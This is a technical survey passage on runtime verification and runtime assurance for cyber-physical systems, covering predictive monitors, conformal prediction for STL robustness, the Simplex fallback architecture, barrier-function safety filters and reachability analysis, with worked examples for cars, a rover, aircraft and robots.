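A monitor checking G ¬contact ("contact never happens") cannot report a violation before the collision. The formula contains nothing about speed or brakes, so the possible continuations include some in which a car one metre from the obstacle stops instantly. To warn earlier, the monitor needs a model of what the car can physically do.

Predictive semantics changes the definition of the verdict only by restricting it to the continuations that the model allows. The verdict is true if all of these satisfy the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) traces this semantics to a 2012 paper by Zhang, Leucker and Dong.

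Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, explains why the model should usually be a simplified one. With an exact model, the monitor would have to determine before the first event whether every possible run obeys the rule. This is the model-checking problem, and it brings back the state explosion that runtime monitoring was supposed to avoid. Leucker therefore uses an over-approximation, a model that allows every run of the real program and possibly others. If the model allows every sequence of events, the monitor gives the ordinary three-valued verdict. As the designer excludes more of the impossible runs, verdicts can come earlier but take more computation.

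Before the tool removes the dead states, it must also combine each Büchi automaton with the model, so that the pair can take a step only if both can. The final monitor can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, warns that monitoring with such assumptions has the same computational complexity as model checking and may no longer be lightweight.

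An example from Bollig (2026) in *Runtime Verification* shows how a model of the system helps a monitor. The system emits p for a while, then either r or an error e, and after that only p forever. The rule is that no error ever occurs. A monitor without the model could never confirm this, but one with the model reports "true" as soon as it reads r, because no continuation in the model contains an error.

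A verdict of "false" can come early too, but whether it comes early enough to prevent the failure depends on what the model includes. Suppose a model of the car includes every possible way of braking, up to 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the car can stop in 25 metres, ignoring any delay, so the verdict turns false when the gap falls below 25 metres. By then it is too late to prevent the crash, since "false" means that nothing in the model avoids it. The warning could still be used to tighten the seat belts. Now suppose the model covers only the main controller, which has a defect and never brakes for stationary obstacles. The verdict turns false as soon as the obstacle is in the car's path, perhaps 100 metres away, and a fallback controller outside the model still has room to stop the car.

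A model can also help a monitor detect faults that no sensor registers, by letting it infer them from their effects. Bollig shows that this is impossible if the system produces the same observations after a fault as without one. In another of Bollig's examples, a visible sign always follows the fault, but there is no limit on how many steps can pass first. A monitor will therefore detect the fault eventually, but designers can't count on detection within a fixed number of steps. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the approach to rules with exact time limits and to imprecise measurements, and reports experiments in which assumptions about the system led to earlier verdicts.

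### A rover in a nuclear waste store

Ferrando and colleagues tested predictive monitoring on a rover that patrols a simulated nuclear waste store and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. The rover continues its mission after a green reading but must return to the entrance and abort after an orange or red one.

Their tool, Predictive Varanus, reuses a model from the design stage, written in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for the order in which a system can perform events. The tool checks each event against the model and rejects the trace if the model doesn't allow the event at that point. Otherwise it passes the event to a predictive LTL monitor, which uses the same model to work out the possible continuations. Ferrando and colleagues monitored three rules: the rover eventually completes its mission (completion), it eventually aborts after an orange or red reading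 (abort), and it visits all five waypoints (coverage).

| Run | Rule | Verdict | Event at which the verdict came | Event at which the outcome was explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | Completion | True | 25 | 25 |
| No hazard | Coverage | True | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading, then abort | Completion | False | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading, then abort | Abort | True | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading, then abort | Completion | False | 13 | 15 |

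In the runs with a hazard, the verdicts came one or two events early. The eight-event gain for coverage overstates the model's benefit because Ferrando and colleagues measured it against the end of the mission. They explain that this verdict came once the rover had visited the last waypoint, when an ordinary monitor without a model would also report "true".

The early verdicts also predict a failed mission, not an accident, since aborting is the correct response to radiation. An operator could use the warning to plan another inspection. The study counts events rather than seconds, so it doesn't show how much lead time the operator would have.

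Over 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, of which the check against the model took only 0.19. Most of the rest was spent on the coverage rule, which needs a larger automaton. When Ferrando and colleagues tried artificial models with many connections between states, the time per event rose steeply, from about 0.3 milliseconds with 10 states to 8 with 50, 65 with 100 and over 700 with 200. With 200 states, preparing the monitor took another six and a half minutes. Such a monitor could not keep up with a system that produces ten events a second. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their prototype and suggest replacing its prediction component with a faster one.

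A further test used generated traces in which one event fixed the outcome and a set number of forced events followed. The monitor gave its verdict 2 events early with one forced event and 21 events early with 20. This confirms that the monitor works as designed, but the benefit in a real system depends on how long outcomes are fixed before they become visible.

### When the model is wrong

Leucker's definition requires the model to allow everything the real system can do. The monitor's verdicts may be wrong if the model leaves out some of this behavior, and they may come late if it allows behavior the system can't produce.

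The car illustrates both errors. Suppose the model allows any braking up to 8 metres per second squared, but the road is icy and the car can manage only 2, so it needs 100 metres to stop. Every verdict is still correct, because the model includes gentle braking. But the verdict doesn't turn false until 25 metres, although the collision becomes unavoidable at 100. If a model built for ice is used on a dry road, the model leaves out hard braking, so the verdict turns false at just under 100 metres, when the car could still stop in 25.

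Predictive Varanus compares every event with the model, so it can detect when the model leaves out real behaviour. If the car with the icy model braked hard, the check would reject the trace at the first measurement of strong deceleration. In one run, the rover carried on with its mission after a red reading, and the tool rejected the trace at the first illegal event. A rejection means that the assumptions behind the predictions no longer apply. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not mean the system has broken the LTL rule. Someone still has to find out whether the rover or the model is at fault.

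The check can't detect that a model allows too much, so it would accept gentle braking on ice as normal behaviour for a dry road. It can also reject a trace too late. In Bollig's example, if the real system could produce an error after r, the monitor would already have reported "true" by the time the error occurred and the check rejected the trace. Varanus also has a permissive mode that ignores events outside the model's vocabulary. This is useful for irrelevant messages, but it could hide a type of failure that nobody modelled.

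### Separating the observed past from the predicted future

A monitor may not need a model of the whole system if the controller already makes predictions. Many controllers for robots and cars generate possible trajectories at each step, rank them and choose one. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes using written rules to filter these trajectories.

Each rule has two parts, a condition on the observed past and a requirement on the predicted future. For example, if a pedestrian has stepped onto a crossing and has not left it since, the car must stay off the crossing until the pedestrian leaves. One monitor uses the observations to track whether the condition holds. While the condition holds, a second monitor checks every predicted trajectory and discards those in which the car drives onto the crossing before the pedestrian leaves. The controller then chooses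 from the remaining trajectories.

The same software can run both the monitor of the past and the monitor of the future. Ulus reverses the requirement on the future into a formula about the past, and the monitor reads each trajectory backwards from its last state to the present. The monitor of the past never rereads old observations, but the monitor of the future has to start again for every trajectory at every step.

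This can take a lot of computing time, because Ulus expects thousands of trajectories with hundreds of states each. The software takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds to process each observation. At 100 nanoseconds per observation, checking one rule on 5,000 trajectories of 300 states takes 0.15 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that makes ten decisions a second unless several processors share the work.

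Because each trajectory is finite, the monitor can treat it as complete and always return a yes-or-no verdict. Anything that must happen "eventually" has to happen before the trajectory ends. This verdict applies only to the predicted trajectory. Leucker's verdicts cover every continuation in the model, but this filter checks only the trajectories that the controller supplies. It offers no protection if the pedestrian does something that none of them includes.

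Ulus deliberately leaves prediction quality to the system that generates the predictions and presents no case study, so there is no evidence yet of how many dangerous trajectories the filter would catch in traffic. Ulus also doesn't specify what the controller should do if the filter discards every trajectory.

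## Forecasts with a statistical guarantee

A predicted trajectory can obey a rule that the real one then breaks. Ulus's filter leaves this problem to whoever supplies the predictions. But engineers with records of previous runs can measure how far off earlier forecasts were and require a safety margin of that size. To do this, they need a number that measures how close a run comes to breaking a rule.

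### Robustness: how nearly a run breaks a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends linear temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators have time limits. For example, G_[0,3](gap ≥ 5) requires a car to stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle throughout the next 3 seconds. If all the limits are finite, a long enough trace always determines whether the rule holds.

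STL also gives each run a robustness value, which states by how much the run meets or misses the rule. The calculation starts from the inequalities and works outwards:

- The inequality gap ≥ 5 has the value gap − 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
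- "p until q" looks at each moment in the interval when q might hold, takes the smaller of q's value then and p's lowest value before then, and keeps the highest result.

A run satisfies the rule if its robustness is positive and breaks the rule if its robustness is negative. Suppose a car 40 metres from an obstacle brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the gap is 24, 16 and 15 metres. The lowest value of gap − 5 is 10, so the robustness is 10 metres. If the car starts braking at 28 metres, it stops 3 metres from the obstacle and the robustness is −2 metres.

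Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. If the car must also stay below 25 metres per second, and that part of the rule has a value of 5, the robustness of the whole rule falls to 5, because "and" takes the smallest value. If the engineer records speed in kilometres per hour, the same part has a value of 18 and the robustness is 10 again. Changing the units can therefore change the size of the robustness but not its sign.

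### From a forecast to a margin

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, turn this value into a predictive monitor. At a chosen time t, the monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the trace so far.
2. A neural network trained on earlier runs forecasts the rest of the trajectory, as far as the rule requires.
3. The monitor computes the robustness of the trace and forecast together.
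4. It subtracts a margin C. If the result is positive, the monitor vouches for the run. If not, it can't give that assurance, and a designer can treat this as an alarm.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the errors on calibration data to bound the error on a new case. For each of K calibration runs, engineers make a forecast at time t and subtract the run's actual robustness from the forecast robustness to get the error. Positive errors are the dangerous ones because they mean the forecast was too optimistic.

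If the new run's error, still unknown, and the K calibration errors all come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from smallest to largest. Ignoring ties, it is no larger than the p-th smallest calibration error with probability p/(K + 1). The permitted error δ is the share of runs on which the margin may be too small, so this probability must be at least 1 − δ, and p must be at least (K + 1)(1 − δ). C is therefore the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest calibration error, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

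With K = 999 and δ = 0.05, the margin is the 950th smallest recorded error, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. The other 49 errors above it are larger. If the margin is 4 metres and the forecast robustness is 10 metres, the monitor reports a lower bound of 6 metres.

The derivation uses only the ranking, so it holds for any forecaster and any distribution of errors. A bad forecaster also gets a valid margin, but one so large that the monitor can rarely certify a run as safe.

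### What the 95 per cent refers to

The guarantee is an average over new runs and over possible sets of calibration runs, so a margin fixed using one particular set may cover more or less than 95 per cent of new runs. The share covered has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration runs and almost 5 points with 19.

A bigger limitation is that a monitor can meet the guarantee and still miss rare failures. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 approaches to an obstacle would end in a collision. A monitor that declared every approach safe would be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, well within a permitted error of 5 per cent, yet it would miss every collision. The monitor can miss a failure only if the forecast error exceeds C, so missed failures make up at most a share δ of all runs. If a share π of runs fail, the detection rate is at least 1 − δ/π. With δ at 5 per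 cent, this lower bound is 75 per cent when 20 per cent of runs fail, but it falls to zero or below when 5 per cent or fewer fail, so it no longer guarantees that any failures are detected.

A smaller δ helps, but it requires more data. The rank of the margin can't exceed K, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. With fewer runs, the margin is infinite and the monitor never classifies anything as safe. For δ = 0.05, the minimum is 19 runs. To guarantee 90 per cent detection of the collisions in the example, δ must be 0.0001, which requires 9,999 runs. For δ = 0.000001, the minimum is 999,999 runs. With only that many, the margin equals the largest recorded error, so a single outlier determines it.

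Engineers can instead calibrate on failed runs alone, which directly guarantees a minimum detection rate. To guarantee 99 per cent, they need at least 99 recorded failures, which takes about 99,000 runs if one run in 1,000 fails. Some failure detectors for robots calibrate on successful runs, which are easier to collect, but this limits false alarms rather than missed failures.

The guarantee also covers only a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. If a monitor checks a run 20 times and each check has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error could reach 100 per cent in the worst case. One remedy is to calibrate on the largest error in each run, but this requires a larger margin. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) evaluates camera-based monitors with both kinds of calibration, for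 a random moment and for a whole episode.

### An aircraft and two lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated F-16 fighter flying a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. They used 1,520 flights for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. At 2.3 seconds into each flight, the monitor had to predict whether the aircraft would stay at or above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds.

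The other tests used a simulated car on a long left turn. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a formula for keeping the car in safe states, which engineers had fitted to expert driving. Each controller drove 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25 after the first 10 seconds. The other required a car more than 1.25 from the centre to return within 5 seconds and stay close for another 5. The permitted error was 5 per cent throughout.

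| System | Rule | Forecast error within the margin (of 100 runs) | No false assurance (of 100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Minimum altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Car, imitation | Stay near the centre | 95 | 99 |
| Car, barrier function | Stay near the centre | 95 | 100 |
| Car, imitation | Return to the centre | 98 | 99 |
| Car, barrier function | Return to the centre | 92 | 98 |

The results in the third column, which tests the guarantee, are consistent with it. Even the 92 is unremarkable, since a monitor with exactly 95 per cent coverage would score 92 or lower about one time in eight. The last column is less informative because it counts a run as a failure only if the monitor certified it and the run then broke the rule. A monitor that never certified any run would therefore score 100. Lindemann and colleagues give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

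An indirect version of the method puts a margin around the predicted state at every future step, then computes the worst robustness within those margins. It can show an operator which part of a rule is in danger and when, but it has to divide δ by the number of steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, this leaves 0.00025 per step and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. With 5,680 runs, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, which explains why this version was more cautious. There was too little calibration data to use it for the car.

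### When the deployed system behaves differently

A margin calculated from simulated runs may be too small for a real machine. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the margin to allow for a limited difference between simulated and real runs. One measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1.

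Suppose this distance is at most ε. If the forecast error exceeds the margin in 5 per cent of runs like those used for calibration, it does so in at most 5 per cent plus ε of deployed runs. Engineers who want the error to exceed the margin in at most a fraction δ of deployed runs must therefore calibrate for δ − ε, and the margin becomes the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉-th smallest calibration error. If ε is at least δ, no finite margin gives this guarantee, however many calibration runs there are.

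Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a simple example. They added random noise to one recorded F-16 altitude curve, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated ε at 0.142 and chose δ = 0.2. With 2,000 calibration runs, adjusting for ε moves the margin from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust version of the direct method reached the intended 80 per cent coverage.

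The other case was a simulated robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector at a moderate speed and then put it down at a target. Between calibration and testing, the range of starting positions shifted by one centimetre in each horizontal direction. For the direct method, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε at 0.051, which is low enough for their choice of δ = 0.2 but too high for a 95 per cent guarantee. They kept only runs in which the arm grasped and placed the box successfully, so the experiment has little to do with serious failures.

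The method's main weakness is that it requires knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs in each setting, but a manufacturer with 800 runs of the deployed system could calibrate on those directly. In practice, the researchers suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, so the guarantee depends on how good that guess is. For a car calibrated on dry roads and driven on ice, ε could be close to 1.

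### Separate margins for separate manoeuvres

Forecasts are also hard to use when several very different futures are possible. A car at a crossroads may turn left, turn right into a one-way street, or go straight. A single interval that covers all three outcomes includes both safe and unsafe values, so it is of little use to the car. A guarantee that holds only on average can also be met when forecasts of rare manoeuvres are bad, because accurate forecasts of common ones make up for them.

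In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calculate a robustness interval for each manoeuvre. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these by manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre, the monitor takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of robustness, then widens or narrows it by a conformal margin calculated from calibration runs of the same manoeuvre. If the rule changes, engineers have to recalculate the margins but not retrain the diffusion model.

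Training used 3,000 trajectories, and testing used 200 starting states with 300 trajectories each. The target was 90 per cent coverage for every manoeuvre.

| Case | Width of single interval | Combined width of separate intervals | Lowest coverage for any manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
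| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

Separate intervals had about half the total width when the manoeuvres led to clearly different outcomes. They were slightly wider for the distance from the other car, where every manoeuvre was safe. Cairoli and colleagues conclude that coverage always met the target, but their figures show coverage of 86.2, 86.6 and 88.0 per cent for some manoeuvres.

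The width in the last row is infinite because the simulated agent rarely took some routes, so there were too few examples of them. The infinite interval correctly shows that the monitor has no basis for a judgement. But warnings often matter most for rare manoeuvres, and separate margins do not supply the missing data.

Some safety limits are difficult to write as a formula. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses a linear model to forecast an aircraft's state a fixed time ahead. It then scores the forecast by its nearest neighbours in recorded data and converts the score into a conformal p-value. In a simulated unsafe flight, the p-value peaked at about the intended lead time before the failure.

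### Neural forecasts without a guarantee

Many forecasters output probabilities without a conformal step. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, compared four neural networks that predict a safety measure much like robustness, but with the sign reversed. Each network outputs a probability distribution for the measure over the coming seconds, and the monitor assesses safety from the unfavourable end of that distribution.

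In one case, a vision network steered a simulated aircraft as it taxied along a runway, where it had to stay within 5 metres and 5 degrees of the centreline. Sharifi and colleagues generated 1,996 scenarios of about 200 seconds each, varying the time of day, the cloud cover and the starting position and angle. The other case was a lane-keeping car, with 175 episodes of about 17.5 seconds each. The researchers set the shortest forecast at 3 seconds, the time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 miles an hour. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network that gives different weights to different parts of the past, predicted imminent violations most accurately in both cases, with acceptable speed and memory use.

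This is useful evidence for choosing between networks, but it probably makes the task look easier than it would be in service. Sharifi and colleagues split every run by time, using the first 70 per cent for training and the last 20 for testing, so the networks had already learned from the beginning of each run they were tested on. Violations were also common, with the aircraft straying too far from the centreline in the test portion of 52 per cent of scenarios. It often followed a line parallel to the centreline, and a forecaster can predict that sort of violation by assuming that the current error will continue.

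If a network's 95 per cent range contains the real outcome only 80 per cent of the time, this method does not correct the error. Calibration runs would reveal the discrepancy, and a conformal margin would widen the range to correct it. Cairoli and colleagues apply this correction to their diffusion model, and engineers could add it to any of the four networks.

Even an uncorrected range can be better than a single forecast. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) describes a city monitor that checks rules such as "the air quality index stays below 100 for the next four hours" against a 95 per cent range. It missed 189 violations, while an ordinary STL monitor missed 267. Feng doesn't give the total number of violations, so the detection rates are unknown.

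*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trains a network to estimate the lead time, meaning how many steps remain until a car breaks a constraint. A prediction takes 52 milliseconds on average, and a car at 20 metres per second travels about a metre in that time. The driving program uses the estimate while it learns, but a monitor would use it to raise an alarm.

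All these networks need examples of failure, which are rare in ordinary driving. *EvoEye* (2026) proposes a loop in which a collision monitor guides the choice of new simulated scenarios and then learns from the results, within a fixed budget of simulation time. Scenarios chosen this way can improve a forecaster, but they can't be used to calibrate it for ordinary driving without a correction, because the conformal margin assumes that calibration runs and new runs come from the same distribution.

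## Runtime assurance: a verified fallback and the correction of commands

Runtime assurance responds to a predicted failure automatically, either by switching to a fallback controller or by correcting the command. Both methods require identifying which states are recoverable.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified main controller with a verified fallback controller. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the main controller can keep operating the system, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

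For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is full braking. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, one control cycle works as follows:

1. The sensors measure the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle.
2. The main controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 4 metres per second squared.
3. The decision module uses a model of the car to predict its state at the next check if it follows this command.
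4. If the predicted state is recoverable, the switch passes the command to the actuators. Otherwise it passes on the fallback controller's command.

Hobbs and colleagues define "recoverable" using a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves while the fallback controller is in control. If the brakes act immediately, this set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. Full braking shrinks the gap and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the car stays in the set until it stops.

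If the car is in the set now, it will still be there at the next check, because either the module has verified the next state or the fallback controller is in control. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the car stays in the set whatever the main controller does, provided that the model predicts the car's motion correctly.

### When to switch

A decision module that leaves the main controller in charge can't intervene until the next check. It can therefore do so only if every state the system could reach before the next check is safe and every state it could be in at that check is recoverable. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) set out this switching condition for the general case in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

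In the earlier example, a car at 20 metres per second needed 35 metres to stop, 10 during the half-second before the brakes take effect and 25 while braking. Suppose the main controller can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared and the module checks every tenth of a second. By the next check, the car could have covered 2.0 metres and be travelling at 20.4 metres per second. It would then need 10.2 metres for the delay and 26.0 for braking. The module must therefore switch when the gap falls below 38.2 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch below 70 metres.

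These figures assume the worst command the main controller could give. A module that reads the actual command can wait longer. If the car is coasting and the module checks every tenth of a second, 37 metres is enough.

For more complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding the recoverable states. In the explicit approach, engineers work out a formula for them in advance, and the module only has to evaluate it. In the implicit approach, the module simulates the fallback controller from the predicted state and checks that the run stays safe and ends in a small region already known to be safe. For a car, that could mean being stopped at the roadside. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so it might circle in clear airspace instead. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft uses the implicit approach.

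Explicit formulas are quick to evaluate, but for complex systems they often leave out many recoverable states, so the fallback takes over too early. Simulation finds more of these states and is easy to adapt when the model changes, but longer simulations take more computing time and are more sensitive to noise. Simulation also checks the run only at separate moments, so a brief violation between two of them could go unnoticed unless engineers add a margin.

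### When to hand control back

After a moment of full braking, the car may have a little room to spare. If the main controller then resumes control and accelerates, the module has to switch back to braking almost immediately. This rapid alternation, called chatter, can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer applies. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's approval. A simple remedy for chatter is to use two thresholds. For example, the car's fallback could take over at 38 metres and keep control until the car has 10 metres more than it needs.

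*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum dwell time, so the main controller resumes only after the fallback controller has stabilised the system. This wait prevents rapid switching, which can destabilise a system even if each controller would be stable on its own, but it also prolongs the interruption to the main controller's task.

### Checking an unverified fallback

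Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a verified fallback controller when a system's dynamics or limits are nonlinear. In their architecture, neither controller needs to be verified, because the decision module stores a plan that it has already checked.

On each cycle, the main controller proposes one command. The fallback controller proposes a sequence that begins with this command and continues with an escape. The module simulates the whole sequence and stores it only if the system would remain safe throughout and could then safely repeat the last command forever. If the check fails or takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

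The safety proof is short. The module starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another, so it always has one to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. But a module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The main controller keeps control throughout if it always gives recoverable commands, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

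They first tested the design on simulated robots that started on a circle of radius 10 and had to cross to the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short so that some plans would be unsafe. At step 11 of the seven-robot test, the fallback controller proposed paths that crossed. The module rejected this plan, and the stored one kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

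The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback controller consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system was a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, and researchers had analysed it mostly for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues set the required separation at 1,500 feet.

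| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the smaller separation is an improvement. Both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much longer detours.

The tests illustrate the theorem but do not estimate how often such a system would fail in service, because they cover a few chosen scenarios and the F-16 model has no random disturbances. Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, one processor handling all 15 could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second cycle. The aircraft started nearly a minute from the centre of the circle, so checking a plan that carried them past one another would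 need faster or additional processors. The robots were much easier to simulate, and the module needed only 1.5 milliseconds to calculate where all seven might go, even allowing for sensor errors.

### Systems with many interacting components

A vehicle may have one controller for planning the mission, another for navigation and a third for the motors. Protecting each one separately doesn't guarantee that the vehicle is safe, because one component's fallback may rely on what another component does. A single decision module for the whole system would have to consider every combination of main and fallback controllers. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, each with its own set of recoverable states.

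Phan and colleagues divide the problem using contracts. Each contract lists what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Engineers prove that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions. They can derive one component's switching condition from the contracts without examining how the other components work.

The example is a rover that has no map and must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the mission planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. The planner needs a guarantee that the return trip will take at most (1 + ε) times the energy of the outward trip, where ε allows for errors. The main navigation controller can't guarantee this, but its fallback can, because it retraces the recorded route. The planner and the navigation component must therefore switch to their fallbacks together, which Phan and colleagues call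 coordinated switching.

The planner switches when the battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)F.

Here E₁ is the most energy the rover can use before the next check, E₂ is the energy it needs to turn round, and E₃ is the most energy it would need to return from its position at the next check to its present one. F is the energy it has used since it left the charging station. For a battery with a capacity of 100, E₁, E₂ and E₃ were 2.03, 1.52 and 2.03.

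In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy left and reached the station with 0.07. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the condition wastes little energy. But they had set ε to zero, so the rover would have been stranded if the return trip had taken 0.25 per cent more energy. A real rover would need a positive ε, so it would have to turn back sooner.

Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft may have separate fallbacks for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and a restricted zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated designs that choose a manoeuvre to satisfy all the limits, but these take much more time and money to develop. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify and upgrade, but the decision module then has to rank the dangers. If it avoids the ground first, the aircraft may enter the restricted zone.

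### Barrier functions

A safety filter corrects the main controller's command instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on the states that the filter treats as safe and negative elsewhere. The filter permits a command only if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly. At the fastest permitted rate, h shrinks exponentially and never becomes negative.

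For a car at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking. If u is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). Substituting this into the condition gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With a = 8 metres per second squared, v = 20 metres per second and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

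| Distance | h | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | acceleration up to 6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | coasting or braking |
| 30 m | 5 m | braking at 6 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | braking at 8 m/s² |

The filter then finds the permitted command u closest to the desired command u_des by minimising (u − u_des)² subject to the barrier condition and the physical limits of the actuators. For the car, that command is the smaller of the desired acceleration and the limit. If the driver coasts at 30 metres, the filter brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but if the driver is already braking at 7, it changes nothing. For a robot with several motors, the filter solves a small quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

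The table shows separate situations, all at 20 metres per second. If a driver kept accelerating, the filter would already be slowing the car once it had less than 45 metres left, so the car would reach the 30-metre point at about 18 metres per second, braking at only about 4 metres per second squared.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 2, the filter doesn't forbid acceleration until 35 metres and then has to increase the braking more sharply. These figures exclude the half-second delay, which an engineer could allow for by subtracting the 10 metres the car covers in that time.

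The method works only if every safe state has at least one permitted command. For the car, full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps h constant. The distance alone would not work as a barrier function. The driver's command affects the speed first and the distance only later, so the condition would place no limit on the command. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a large set of states that each have a permitted command. Engineers can sometimes guess a suitable function, but usually they have to compute the set.

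### Computing the recoverable states

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the recoverable states by working backwards from failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives a compact version. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is negative if the system has failed. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will encounter from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. If V(s) is negative, failure is inevitable. The values satisfy

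V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that an action leads to and the maximum covers all available actions. In words, a state is only as safe as its present margin or the best state that can follow it, whichever is worse.

The car is 45 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its margin is that distance. After one second of full braking, it is 29 metres away at 12 metres per second. It needs 9 metres to stop, so the value there is 20. After one second of coasting instead, it is 25 metres away and needs all 25 to stop, so the value is 0. The higher value is 20, which is below the present margin of 45, so V = 20. This equals h at 45 metres, so the barrier function in the previous example was the value function for this car.

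A computer usually doesn't have such a formula, so it places a grid over the possible states, starts with the margin at each point and updates the values until they settle. If something outside the system's control can interfere, such as wind, the calculation assumes the worst disturbance at each step. Designers apply the same backward reasoning to separate moves when they compute shields using safety games on finite models.

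The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and six variables need a trillion. The F-16 model used by Mehmood and colleagues has 16 variables for each aircraft, which would need 10³² points. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about six variables on standard hardware.

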